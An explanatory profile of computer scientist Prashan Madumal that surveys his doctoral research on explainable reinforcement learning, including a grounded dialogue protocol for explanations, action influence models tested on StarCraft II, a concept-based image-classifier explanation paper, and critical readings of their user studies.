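# Prashan Madumal: education, doctoral research on explainable agents, and later career

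## Who is Prashan Madumal, and where has he studied and worked?

Prashan Madumal is a computer scientist who works on explainable AI. He earned his PhD at the University of Melbourne and then became a postdoctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute. Most of his research is about how software agents that learn by trial and error can explain their actions in a way that suits how people explain things to one another. During his PhD, he and his supervisors studied explanation as a kind of conversation. They also developed the action influence model, a method for explaining an agent's actions through causes and effects, and then extended it to "distal" explanations, which include the later actions that a present action makes possible.

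### The field and its terms

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. It dates back to the era of expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) attribute the field's recent revival to users' lack of trust and to proposed regulation. They also criticize much of the field for paying little attention to the people meant to use the explanations.

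Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The problem is usually formalized as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. For rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the goal is to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. In the simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II that Madumal's team used, the model of the agent had nine state variables, such as the number of workers and of supply depots. The agent chose among four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train an offensive unit, or attack.

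A model-free agent learns what to do without learning how its environment works. It can play well yet have no information about what would have happened if it had built barracks instead. Madumal and colleagues therefore argue that a policy alone is not enough to answer a "why not?" question.

Explainable agency is an autonomous agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. Langley and colleagues used the term in their 2017 paper *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, which *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites. Madumal used it in the titles of two short papers on his thesis in progress, *Explainable Agency in Intelligent Agents* (2019) and *Explainable Agency in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020).

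### Doctorate at Melbourne

Madumal did his doctoral research in Melbourne's School of Computing and Information Systems. Talking Robotics' speaker page from those years, *Prashan Madumal*, links him to the school's AI and Autonomy Lab and lists his interests as agent explainability, reinforcement learning, causal learning and human-agent interaction. Tim Miller was his main supervisor. Miller's *Students* page gives the topic as explainable reinforcement learning and lists Liz Sonenberg and Frank Vetere as the other supervisors.

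Miller, who now recruits students at the University of Queensland, works on explanation in AI and what the field can learn about it from the social sciences. Sonenberg has worked on how people monitor and collaborate with intelligent agents, and co-wrote *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (2020). Miller, Sonenberg and Vetere co-wrote both the dialogue study and the causal paper with Madumal.

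All four took part in a research project described on the University of Melbourne's *Explainable artificial intelligence* page. Miller led it, and Madumal, Abeer Alshehri and Henrietta Lyons were its three graduate researchers. The group set out to study what people want explained and what makes an explanation good for the person who receives it. It also sought ways to extract causes from opaque decision-making models and communicate them. The project drew on computer science, cognitive science, social psychology and human-computer interaction, and treated explanation as an interaction between a person and a machine. This view of explanation shaped Madumal's thesis from its first part onwards.

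The Australian Research Council, the Defence Science and Technology Group and Microsoft Research funded the project. The council's grant, DP190103414, was titled *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence: A Human-Centred Approach*. Madumal held a University of Melbourne research scholarship, and in October 2020 he won a Google PhD Fellowship, from a programme Google began in 2009 for graduate students in computer science and related fields. Kim (2020), in *Announcing the 2020 Google PhD Fellows*, lists him as one of six fellows in human-computer interaction.

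The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Prashan Madumal* page dates his degree to 2021 and gives the thesis title as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, which is also the title of his best-known paper. Miller's list dates the award to July 2022. Both dates can be correct if 2021 is the year of the thesis and 2022 the year of the formal award.

### Oxford, and what the record leaves out

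At Oxford, Madumal joined the Programme on the Governance of Emerging Technologies, which investigates legal, ethical and social aspects of AI and other new information technologies. His Oxford Internet Institute profile lists his focus as trustworthy AI and explainability. It also describes a project to evaluate how well accountability tools address explainability, bias and fairness in AI. The researchers planned to develop a "trustworthiness auditing meta-toolkit" and validate it through case studies in healthcare and open science. Oxford does not specify Madumal's role in the project. The move took him from building explanations towards assessing tools that others build, though his listed interests still include reinforcement learning and causal learning.

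He publishes as Prashan Madumal, but the web address of his Oxford profile contains a longer form of his name, Prashan Mathugama Babun Appuhamilage. His Melbourne papers also list a university username based on "Mathugama", so readers may find him under either name.

Oxford gives no start or end date for the post. Neither the Oxford profile nor the Melbourne pages mention a first degree, a PhD start date or a job after Oxford.

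### Main publications

The bibliography site CSAuthors, on its page *Prashan Madumal*, counts at least 13 works between 2018 and 2021, including the thesis. The main ones are:

- 2018: *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint.
- 2019: *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the dialogue study, at the agents conference AAMAS.
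- 2020: *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, on action influence models, at the general AI conference AAAI. A preprint came out in 2019.
- 2020: the preprint on distal explanations, under the title *Distal Explanations for Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents*.
- 2021: *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, at AAAI, after a preprint in 2020.
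- 2021: the doctoral thesis.

### Explaining image classifiers through concepts

The paper on invertible explanations is about programs that classify images, rather than the kind of agents Madumal studied in his thesis. Ruihan Zhang, another of Miller's doctoral students, was the first author and Madumal was the second. The other authors were Miller, Krista Ehinger and Benjamin Rubinstein.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) classifies an image by passing it through a series of layers. Many methods explain the classification by marking the pixels that most influenced it. But a marked patch on a dog's head doesn't show whether the ear, the eye or the fur mattered. Concept-based methods look for such features in the network's internal activity. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues automated this search with ACE, a method that cuts images of one class into segments and groups the segments that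 produce similar activity.

In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) found two faults in ACE. The importance it assigns to a concept can vary from image to image. It also discards some segments and treats each of the rest as either in a group or not, which makes it hard to turn an explanation back into a prediction and see how much information was lost.

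Their alternative splits the network at a late layer. The part before the split turns an image into a feature map, a grid of h × w positions with c numbers at each. The part after it turns the feature map into a score for each class. The researchers take n images of one class and stack all the positions into a matrix V, with n·h·w rows and c columns. They then look for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to V:

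V = SP + U, with no negative entries in S or P.

Each row of P is one concept, represented as a direction in the network's internal space. S records how strongly each concept is present at each position. U is the remainder, which the procedure minimizes. The technique, non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), doesn't allow negative numbers, which suits these networks because their activation function never outputs them.

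P stays fixed after training, so the researchers can score a new image on the same concepts. They can also reverse the process by multiplying S by P, then feed the result into the rest of the network and compare the prediction with the original. The term "invertible" refers to this reversal, and the comparison measures fidelity, or how closely the explanation reproduces what the network does.

The concepts also need weights, to show how much each one contributes to a class score. In many networks the last feature map goes through only two more steps. The network averages each of the c numbers over all positions (global average pooling, GAP) and then takes a weighted sum, with weights W and a constant b. The score is then

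GAP(S)PW + GAP(U)W + b,

and the weights of the concepts are simply PW, the same for every image. At earlier layers the weights can vary with the input, and the method has to estimate them as averages. This is why the team preferred the last layer.

Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and with clustering, which assigns each position to the nearest group centre. They used clustering instead of testing ACE directly because they assumed that grouping positions gives much the same concepts as grouping segments.

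They measured fidelity on two versions of the ResNet50 network, one trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and one on 200 classes of birds, with between 5 and 50 concepts per class. PCA was the most faithful. NMF was close behind but fell further behind as the number of concepts grew, and clustering was the least faithful. The researchers also tried using the simplified model itself as the classifier. With 30 or more concepts, accuracy fell by 2–5% for NMF and PCA. The explanation would then match the working model exactly, which might justify the lower accuracy in fields where a wrong explanation does harm.

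To test whether people could understand the concepts, the team recruited participants through Amazon's crowd-work platform Mechanical Turk, and 157 completed the survey. Each saw an image with one region highlighted and had to pick the matching concept from five candidates, each represented by sample images. Random guesses would be correct 20% of the time. The researchers randomly split the participants into nine groups of about 17, one for each pairing of a method with a network and image collection.

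| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA | p-value, NMF against clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% | 0.159 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% | 0.019 |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% | 1.00 |

The percentages are average shares of correct matches. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equal, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. NMF clearly beat PCA in all three settings, but it beat clustering by that standard in only one. The abstract's claim of "superior performance in interpretability and fidelity" for NMF is too strong, since PCA was more faithful and clustering was often about as easy to understand. The claim in the body of the paper, that NMF concepts are "at least equally interpretable" to those from clustering, is more careful. The case for NMF is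 that it did reasonably well on both interpretability and fidelity, while PCA and clustering each failed on one.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a geometrical reason. Suppose one axis of the network's internal space represents "mouth" and another "eyes", and only positive values are meaningful. PCA moves the origin to the middle of the data, so some of its directions point towards negative values and match nothing a person would recognise. Clustering keeps sensible directions but may need many groups to cover the data, several of them nearly the same.

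Participants also wrote a one- or two-word label for each concept, and the team measured how far the labels agreed. Agreement differed significantly between methods only for the birds, where PCA did worse than the other two. Participants' ratings of the explanations differed even less. On ImageNet with ResNet50, people who saw PCA concepts were about as confident on average as those who saw NMF concepts (78.3% and 77.7%), but they got only 37.8% of the matches right, compared with 74.4% for NMF. Madumal's StarCraft study also collected ratings and asked participants to predict what the agent would do next.

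## What did the thesis set out to do, and what did it find about explanation as conversation?

Searches turned up no public copy of the finished thesis, so its chapters and conclusions remain unknown. This account is based on two short papers Madumal wrote for doctoral consortia (conference sessions where PhD students present unfinished work) and on the research papers he wrote with his supervisors.

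### The argument

Madumal's main supervisor, Miller, provided the starting point. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller observed that most researchers in the field rely only on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, and suggested starting from how people explain things to each other. Madumal took this up in 2019. Psychologists and philosophers had long studied how people produce, select and judge explanations, but AI researchers were making little use of this research. In a talk summary on the speaker page *Prashan Madumal*, Madumal described much of the field's work as done "in a vacuum".

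His case for doing otherwise begins with Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle's 2017 observation that people attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to intelligent agents. Madumal reasoned that people will therefore probably also try to explain an agent's behaviour the way they explain a person's, by looking for causes. He borrowed a "causal ladder" from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, or noticing what goes with what. The next is intervention, or working out what an action would change. The highest is counterfactual reasoning about what would have happened under other conditions, and only this can answer a question such as "why did P happen instead of Q?" Madumal cited a 2009 study by Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami for the claim that people most want such systems to answer "why" and "why not" questions. Most explainable systems couldn't reliably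 answer these because they couldn't reason counterfactually.

Madumal hypothesized that agents should imitate human explanation, reasoning that it is easier for a machine to adapt to people than for people to learn an unfamiliar kind of explanation. In 2020 he still called this only "plausible". The hypothesis includes two predictions, that people will understand human-like explanations better and that they will accept them more readily. The dialogue study did not test either prediction, and one could be true without the other. For example, people might accept a familiar-sounding explanation but be no better at predicting what the agent will do.

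### Two processes and two halves of a thesis

Miller divides explanation into two processes. In the cognitive process, the explainer works out the causes of an event and selects some of them as the explanation. In the social process, the explainer passes that knowledge to the explainee, usually through interaction, until the explainee has enough information to understand the causes.

Suppose a StarCraft II agent builds barracks. The cognitive process includes tracing how barracks affect the number of soldiers and how soldiers affect the number of enemy buildings destroyed, and deciding which of those links to mention. The social process begins when a player asks about the barracks, hears the answer and objects that more workers would have been better.

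Madumal based his thesis on this division. He assigned the cognitive process to an "explainable model", which became his work on causal models, and the social process to an "explanation interface", which became his dialogue study.

In 2019 he had several plans for the causal half. An explainee may have an incomplete or different picture of how the agent's world works, so he wanted to develop explanations that accounted for this and algorithms that updated the picture. He also wanted to vary the level of detail, as people do when they start from a rough causal template and fill it in. His method needed a person to supply the causal links in advance, so he planned to have the agent discover them. He would start with dynamic Bayesian networks, which represent how variables at one moment affect variables at the next. For the dialogue half, he planned to improve the model and test it in other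 settings.

By 2020 the first two plans had more or less merged. A large causal graph could overwhelm the person receiving the explanation, so Madumal was working on simplifying it according to what that person already knew. He based this work on causal ordering, from a 1994 paper by Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon. Learning the causal structure was still future work. He listed the dialogue model under completed research, with no further plans for it.

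### Coding 398 conversations

Researchers, notably the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, had already proposed models of explanatory dialogue. Madumal's team objected that these models were idealized, were not based on real conversations, and seemed to lack loops, in which people return to the same point several times. *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2018) therefore derived a model from transcripts. *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) added a formal definition and a test with people.

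The team used grounded theory, a method Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in 1967 for building a theory from data instead of testing a hypothesis. They labelled each small piece of the transcripts by hand with a code, such as "why question" or "explanation". They then grouped related codes into categories and derived a model from the codes, the categories and the relations between them. The 2019 version has 17 codes in five categories: dialogue boundaries, questions, explanations, arguments, and return questions, which ask for clarification or follow up on an answer.

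| Who explains to whom | Source | Dialogues | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Various people to the same interviewer | Journalists' interviews | 88 | 2 |
| One person to various interviewers | Interviews with Malcolm Turnbull, then Australia's prime minister | 30 | 3 |
| A chatbot to people | Judges' conversations at the 2016 Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | 68 | 4 |
| People to a chatbot | Conversation with Eliza, an early chatbot | 17 | 1 |
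| Many people to many others | "Ask me anything" sessions on Reddit | 50 | 5 |
| One person to several questioners | Cases in the US Supreme Court | 145 | 5 |

This is a large collection for the subject. *Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations* (2024) mentions it alongside Wachsmuth and Alshomary's 2022 corpus of 65 dialogues between an expert and people with different levels of expertise. But more than a third of the Melbourne dialogues come from five court transcripts, and lawyers answering judges may not be a good model for software answering its users. The chatbots were made for conversation and had no decisions of their own to explain. Neither version of Madumal's paper reports how many people did the coding or how often they agreed, which matters because the model depends on labels assigned by hand.

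Although the thesis was built around "why", the most common questions were "what" questions, a catch-all category that also included "where", "which", "do" and "is" questions. Typical dialogues of every type contained several explanations, acknowledgements and "what" questions.

People talked to chatbots differently than they talked to each other. They almost never gave a chatbot the background to a question, and the researchers thought this might be because people assumed it wouldn't understand. They also rarely argued with chatbots, though arguments between people were common except on Reddit. The chatbots asked more questions back than human explainers did, but only because the contest chatbot repeatedly asked unrelated questions, which hid its weaknesses.

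Except on Reddit, dialogues most often ended with an explanation, and any thanks or agreement from the explainee came earlier. The transcripts leave out nods and other gestures, so the team may have missed some acknowledgements.

### The protocol

The resulting protocol sets rules for who may do what next. A dialogue usually opens with a question, but it can also open with an explanation or an argument. The explainer either answers or asks for clarification. The explainee can then acknowledge the explanation, and the explainer can acknowledge that in turn. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) describes this "double acknowledgement" as the protocol's way of confirming understanding.

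If the explainee asks a follow-up question, the explainer explains further, and they can repeat this as often as they like while they stay on the topic. A question on a new topic starts a new dialogue. The explainee can also dispute an explanation, which starts an argument within the dialogue. The explainer accepts the point or counters it, and the two then return to the explanation or stop.

To formalize these rules, Madumal and colleagues used the agent dialogue framework that Peter McBurney and Simon Parsons published in 2002. It treats a conversation as a game in which each utterance is a move, and defines a dialogue G as

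G = (Θ, R, T, CF).

Θ is the set of legal moves. R contains the rules for combining them, T the rules for ending, and CF the commitments that speakers take on by what they say. The team left CF undefined because they couldn't observe commitments in the transcripts. They defined one dialogue for explanation and another for argument:

| | Explanation | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | explain, affirm, explain further, return question | affirm argument, counter-argument, explain further |
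| Moves that can end it | affirm, explain | affirm argument, counter-argument |

Separate control moves begin and end each dialogue, and allow the argument to sit inside the explanation.

The framework also has a layer for topics, which the team left open because it depends on the application. This makes the protocol easy to reuse, but the rules cover only the form of a conversation, so an agent could obey all of them and still give an irrelevant cause every time. *Tell me more* (2024) fills in part of this layer. It extends the Melbourne model by requiring each explanation to have a target (the thing to explain) and an intent (what the person wants from the answer). In its example, an applicant who already has one explanation asks what they could do about the result, and the system replies with a counterfactual.

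### An exchange from Ticket to Ride

The team's worked example uses *Ticket to Ride*, a game in which players compete to build railway routes between cities. In a two-player game only one player can claim each route, so it helps to know where the opponent plans to build. A software agent advised one player by predicting these plans from the opponent's moves and gaze, which an eye tracker recorded.

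The agent first explained that the opponent was looking at the route from Duluth to Omaha and would try to extend it to Kansas City. The player asked whether the opponent was going to Pittsburgh, which counts as a return question. The agent further explained that the opponent would try to extend a path from Pittsburgh through Atlanta to Houston, which it had looked at repeatedly.

The player disagreed and named El Paso instead, which began an argument. The agent accepted the point, saying that the opponent was now looking at El Paso and that the route would probably run there from Little Rock through Dallas. This ended both the argument and the dialogue.

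The player's screen also showed the opponent's gaze as a heat map, which may be why the player felt able to contradict the agent. With a one-off explanation, the player would have received the prediction about Kansas City but had no chance to bring up El Paso.

### Comparison with Walton

The Melbourne team compared their protocol with a ten-part model from a 2016 paper by Walton and Floris Bex. Both models follow the same basic sequence and allow shifts between explanation and argument. The team claimed that their protocol had the advantage of handling both arguments embedded in an explanation and repeated rounds of explaining.

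Walton's model includes an examination after the explanation, in which the participants check whether the explanation worked. The Melbourne protocol has no such stage; the explainee simply affirms that they have understood. Madumal and colleagues acknowledged this as a key limitation in 2018. They had found no examinations in their transcripts, but added that lessons or oral exams would probably have contained some.

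This is a weakness of deriving a protocol from what people happen to do. Journalists and judges rarely need to prove that they have understood an answer, but someone relying on an AI system's advice may need to have their understanding checked. People can also be wrong about their own understanding, as the confidence ratings in the image study by Zhang and colleagues showed.

### A test with a hidden human

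In the 2019 test, 14 people from one university, aged 23 to 31, each played *Ticket to Ride* for up to half an hour with the agent's help. They could type to it in ordinary language whenever they liked, or ignore it. They didn't know that a person in an observation room was writing its replies, a setup researchers call a Wizard of Oz study. The agent's software made the predictions, and the "wizard" put them into words and added reasons, such as where the opponent had been looking or what they had already built. The wizard followed the protocol's rules and sent a stock reply when unable to answer.

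The games produced 101 explanation dialogues, about seven per player, and 96 of them fitted the protocol. The other five did not fit because moves overlapped. In one, the player acknowledged an explanation, asked a follow-up question and then started an argument before the question had been dealt with. The protocol requires people to take these steps in turn, which they do not do in ordinary conversation. The team proposed allowing parallel moves in a later version.

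The 95% fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the wizard was told to follow the protocol and the agent's side of each conversation therefore conformed by design. Only the players could break the rules, and they had plenty of freedom within them. After an explanation, they could acknowledge it, ask more, object or drop the subject. The researchers also didn't check how many of the 101 dialogues would have fitted Walton's model, so their conclusion that the protocol captures explanation "more accurately" than existing models goes beyond the evidence.

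The test is more useful as evidence about arguing, because at least some players argued with what they believed was software. The team had found arguments in conversations between people but almost none in conversations with chatbots, so players might never have used the part of the protocol that covers arguing.

The study didn't establish whether the conversations helped anyone. The researchers didn't measure whether players understood the predictions, found the explanations good or won more games, and no group received one-off explanations for comparison. Following the protocol also doesn't guarantee a successful exchange. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) compares the Melbourne protocol, with one link removed, to a protocol called PXP. It proves that PXP can reproduce, in no more steps, every conversation the Melbourne rules allow, but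 some of those conversations don't meet the paper's formal definitions of intelligibility.

Later experiments give better evidence that conversation helps. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), half the participants discussed explanations of an image classifier with a human expert and half read about them alone. Conversation improved comprehension, acceptance and trust. Reading alone lowered acceptance and did not improve comprehension or trust. The benefit of conversation may partly depend on an expert's skill that software would lack. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) compared a dialogue system with static explanations, and participants who used the dialogue system understood the model better (p < 0.004). Both results support Madumal's preference for conversation over one-off explanations, but neither study tested his particular order of moves.

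Putting this into working software took longer. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) describes the field as still in its early stages, with earlier systems relying on templates and answering only a limited set of questions. The system it introduces can discuss an explanation in free-form conversation, which makes a fixed list of permitted moves less necessary, but users can still say they understand when they don't.

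## How does an action influence model explain an agent, and did it help people?

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal and colleagues pair an agent with a rough causal model of its world. A program uses this model to answer "why?" and "why not?" questions about the agent's actions, giving reasons that the dialogue protocol doesn't supply.

### Structural causal models

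A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that show how each depends on others. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) gives the example of two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a dry forest. Three of the variables record whether the first match falls, whether the second does and whether the forest burns down. These are endogenous, meaning the model's equations determine their values. The arsonists' intentions are exogenous, meaning their values come from outside the model.

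The model is a pair M = (S, F). The signature S = (U, V, R) contains the exogenous variables U, the endogenous variables V, and the range R of values each variable can take. F contains one equation for each endogenous variable, giving the variable's value in terms of the others.

Let 1 mean that something happens and 0 that it doesn't. If either match is enough to burn down the forest, the equation for the fire is

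fire = max(match 1, match 2).

If it takes both matches, the equation is

fire = min(match 1, match 2).

The graph of this model is the same in both cases, with an arrow from each match to the fire. Only the equations show what would have happened if the first arsonist had kept the match. Setting match 1 to 0 and leaving match 2 at 1 gives a fire in the first case but not in the second. Influence runs only in the direction of the arrows, so forcing the fire to 0 does not change the matches.

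### A separate equation for each action

In StarCraft II, an army's size changes differently depending on whether the agent trains soldiers, builds something or attacks. A single equation for each variable doesn't capture this. Madumal's team therefore created the action influence model, which adds the agent's actions to the signature and gives each variable X a separate equation, F(X, A), for each action A that influences it.

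In the graph of an action influence model, every arrow is labelled with an action. The StarCraft II graph has nine variables: the numbers of workers, supply depots and barracks, the enemy's location, the number, health and location of the agent's own units, and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. Supply depots raise the limit on army size, and barracks train soldiers. An arrow labelled "train offensive unit" runs from each of them to the number of the agent's units. The numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed have no outgoing arrows, and the model treats them as the agent's rewards.

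A person has to draw this graph. Madumal and colleagues argue that deciding the direction of causation is much easier than modelling the whole game, and that one can check the arrows against data.

The program learns the equations while the agent trains. At each time step it stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then draws random samples from this store, a technique called experience replay, and uses regression to fit the equations to them. Each sample updates only the equations for the action it contains. If the agent built a supply depot, for example, the program updates the equation linking workers to supply depots and leaves the others alone. With linear regression, the equation F(units, train) has the form

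units = β₀ + β₁ × depots + β₂ × barracks,

where the program estimates the three β values from the samples. Other kinds of regression also work. The agent itself remains model-free, because it doesn't use the equations to choose its actions. They only need to be accurate enough to support an explanation.

### Reading explanations off the graph

To explain an action, the program gives every variable its current value, finds the arrow labelled with that action and follows the graph until it reaches the rewards. A complete explanation contains the whole chain, from the variable the action changes directly to the rewards. For building a supply depot, the chain runs from depots to units, then to destroyed units and destroyed buildings.

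A minimally complete explanation keeps only the first variable, the rewards and the variables immediately before the rewards. The team based this on a 1997 paper by John McClure and Denis Hilton, which found that the goal is the most important thing to mention when explaining an action. An agent's goal is its reward, but a reward is only a number, so the variables just before it serve as a goal that people can understand. The first variable gives the immediate reason for the action. The supply depot chain is so short that its complete and minimally complete explanations are the same.

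This rule gives everyone the same explanation. Madumal's team assumed they had no information about what the person receiving it already knew. Halpern and Pearl, by contrast, define an explanation relative to what a person already knows. Someone who knows that a man with lung cancer worked with asbestos may only need to hear how asbestos causes cancer, while someone who already knows how asbestos causes cancer may only need to hear about his job.

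### "Why not build barracks?"

A contrastive explanation answers "why this and not that?" by giving only the differences between the two cases. Miller (2018) formalised this idea in *Contrastive Explanation*, building on the work of the philosopher Peter Lipton. If someone asks why a program classified a bird as a crow instead of a magpie, a good answer mentions the magpie's white colouring, not the beak and feathers that both birds have.

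An action influence model produces contrastive explanations by finding differences between two causal chains, one for the action the agent took and one for the alternative. For the alternative, the program keeps the variables that come before the action at their current values and uses the equations to simulate those that come after it.

In the team's example, the agent builds a supply depot and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. The chain for barracks runs from barracks to units, and then to destroyed units and buildings. The program compares these values:

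| | Workers | Supply depots | Barracks | Own units | Destroyed units | Destroyed buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 12 | 1 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |
| Counterfactual | 12 | 3 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |

The actual and counterfactual values differ only in the number of supply depots, and the agent has one. The counterfactual values are meant to be the best conditions for choosing the alternative, so building barracks would have made sense with three depots. A template turns this into a sentence: it is more desirable to build a supply depot, to have more supply depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The sentence leaves out the numbers 1 and 3, so the player doesn't learn how many depots would be enough.

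The example also doesn't follow from the team's definition. Supply depots aren't on the chain that starts with barracks, so simulating that chain can't raise their number from 1 to 3. The program must find the best number of depots in a way the definition doesn't describe.

In an earlier version of the paper, Madumal and colleagues gave a clearer answer to the same question. They explained that the agent trained marines instead of building barracks because it already had two barracks, the optimal number, and more units would help it destroy the enemy. When several explanations were possible, the program picked the one whose variables were furthest in total from their optimal values, on the theory that the most surprising fact best resolves a person's confusion. The published version leaves this rule out.

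### Can the model predict the agent?

Before involving people, the team tested whether a program could use the equations to predict the agent's next action. They reasoned that a model would be of little use to a person if it failed this test.

The program uses each equation to predict a variable's next value, then picks the action whose equation predicts the largest change from the current value. This assumes that the agent takes whichever action has the biggest effect. The assumption matters because the equations describe the environment and not the agent's policy, as the team later acknowledged in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*.

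The team ran the test on StarCraft II and five standard RL benchmarks, using a different training algorithm for each. They compared linear regression, decision trees and a small neural network.

| Domain | State variables | Actions | Linear regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 4 | 2 | 83.8% | 81.6% | 86.0% |
| MountainCar (drive up a hill) | 3 | 3 | 69.7% | 57.8% | 69.6% |
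| Taxi (carry passengers) | 4 | 6 | 68.2% | 74.2% | 67.9% |
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 8 | 4 | 68.4% | 63.7% | 72.1% |
| BipedalWalker (walk on two legs) | 14 | 4 | 56.9% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| StarCraft II | 9 | 4 | 94.7% | 91.8% | 91.4% |

Linear regression was usually good enough. The neural network was at most about four percentage points more accurate, and in StarCraft II it was less accurate and took 3.33 seconds to train, compared with 0.144 seconds for linear regression. Accuracy was lowest in BipedalWalker, where the agent chooses how much force to apply, because the model can't handle such continuous actions accurately.

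The team attributed the high score in StarCraft II to the game's clear causal structure, but they had also cut the game down to four actions. They didn't report how often a program would be right if it always guessed the agent's most common action, which makes all of these scores hard to judge. In CartPole, which has only two actions, random guessing would be right half the time.

### The study of 120 people

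Madumal and colleagues then tested whether causal explanations help people understand an agent's strategy, and whether better understanding makes people trust the agent more. Tests with ordinary users were uncommon in this field. Puiutta and Veith (2020) reviewed 13 methods in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and found that researchers had evaluated only five of them for user satisfaction or usefulness.

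The team recruited 120 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and divided them evenly into four groups:

- **No explanation:** participants only watched clips of the game.
- **Relevant variables:** participants also learned which variable an action was likely to increase, using a template from a 2009 paper by Omar Khan, Pascal Poupart and James Black.
- **Causal:** participants received explanations from the action influence model.
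- **Detailed causal:** participants received explanations from a larger version of the model, which split actions such as building barracks into smaller steps, such as selecting a worker and choosing a position.

Participants were 34 years old on average and rated their experience of StarCraft II at about 2 out of 5. They first learned to recognize the agent's actions, and anyone who failed a check on this could not continue. They then watched five 15-second clips. After each clip, those in the explanation groups could ask as many "why?" and "why not?" questions as they liked. The answers came as text with a picture of the relevant part of the graph.

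The team measured understanding through task prediction. Participants watched eight more clips, each 10 seconds long, and chose what the agent would do next from three options, or answered "I don't know". Four clips showed behaviour that participants could explain with a causal chain they had already seen. The other four showed new behaviour that participants could work out by combining chains. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0, for a maximum of 16. The team discarded data from people who rushed through the tasks or gave careless written answers.

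The causal group had the highest average score, at 10.90. The detailed causal group averaged 10.20, the relevant variables group 8.97 and the group without explanations 8.53. The four groups differed significantly overall (p = 0.003). The comparisons between pairs of groups were as follows:

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal and no explanation | 2.40 | 0.53 to 4.27 | 0.006 |
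| Causal and relevant variables | 1.97 | 0.10 to 3.83 | 0.034 |
| Detailed causal and no explanation | 1.67 | −0.20 to 3.53 | 0.097 |
| Detailed causal and relevant variables | 1.23 | −0.63 to 3.10 | 0.316 |
| Causal and detailed causal | 0.73 | −1.13 to 2.60 | 0.735 |
| Relevant variables and no explanation | 0.43 | −1.43 to 2.30 | 0.930 |

The paper's text lists the first two pairs in reverse order, so 0.006 appears to belong to the comparison with relevant variables. The table is more likely to be right, because the larger difference has the smaller p-value there.

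A participant could score 8 points by answering "I don't know" every time, so the team also recalculated the scores with no points for that answer. The averages barely changed, which means people seldom gave that answer. By the recalculated scores, the causal group got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right, compared with 4.5 for the relevant-variables group and 4.2 for the group with no explanation.

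Causal explanations helped people make roughly one more correct prediction in every eight. The comparison with relevant variables is more informative, because both groups received text and a graph and differed mainly in what these contained. It is also less certain, because its confidence interval comes close to zero. The detailed version didn't do significantly better than either baseline or significantly worse than the simpler version, so it is unclear from this study whether the extra detail did harm.

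Participants' scores were not significantly correlated with their experience of StarCraft II or, within the causal group, with the number of questions they asked. Participants did slightly worse on new behaviour than on familiar behaviour. According to the earlier version of the paper, they could still see explanations while making their predictions, so the test measured how well they could apply an explanation rather than remember it.

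Task prediction is also only one way to measure understanding. The team used methods from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), which recommends combining several measures because people who do well on one kind of task may do badly on another.

### Satisfaction and trust

Participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 after each of the five clips. Causal explanations scored higher than relevant-variable explanations for completeness (by 0.87 points, p = 0.012), satisfaction (0.74, p = 0.029) and sufficient detail (1.01, p = 0.002). Only their rating for sufficient detail was significantly higher than with no explanation (0.75, p = 0.039). It isn't clear what people who received no explanation were rating.

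The causal group predicted the agent's actions better, but people's ratings of how well they understood the agent did not differ significantly in either comparison.

The groups did not differ significantly on any of the four trust measures, which were confidence in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe it seemed. The abstract nevertheless says that causal explanations did better on understanding, satisfaction and trust. The introduction and results section correctly say that the effect on trust was not significant, as do Puiutta and Veith.

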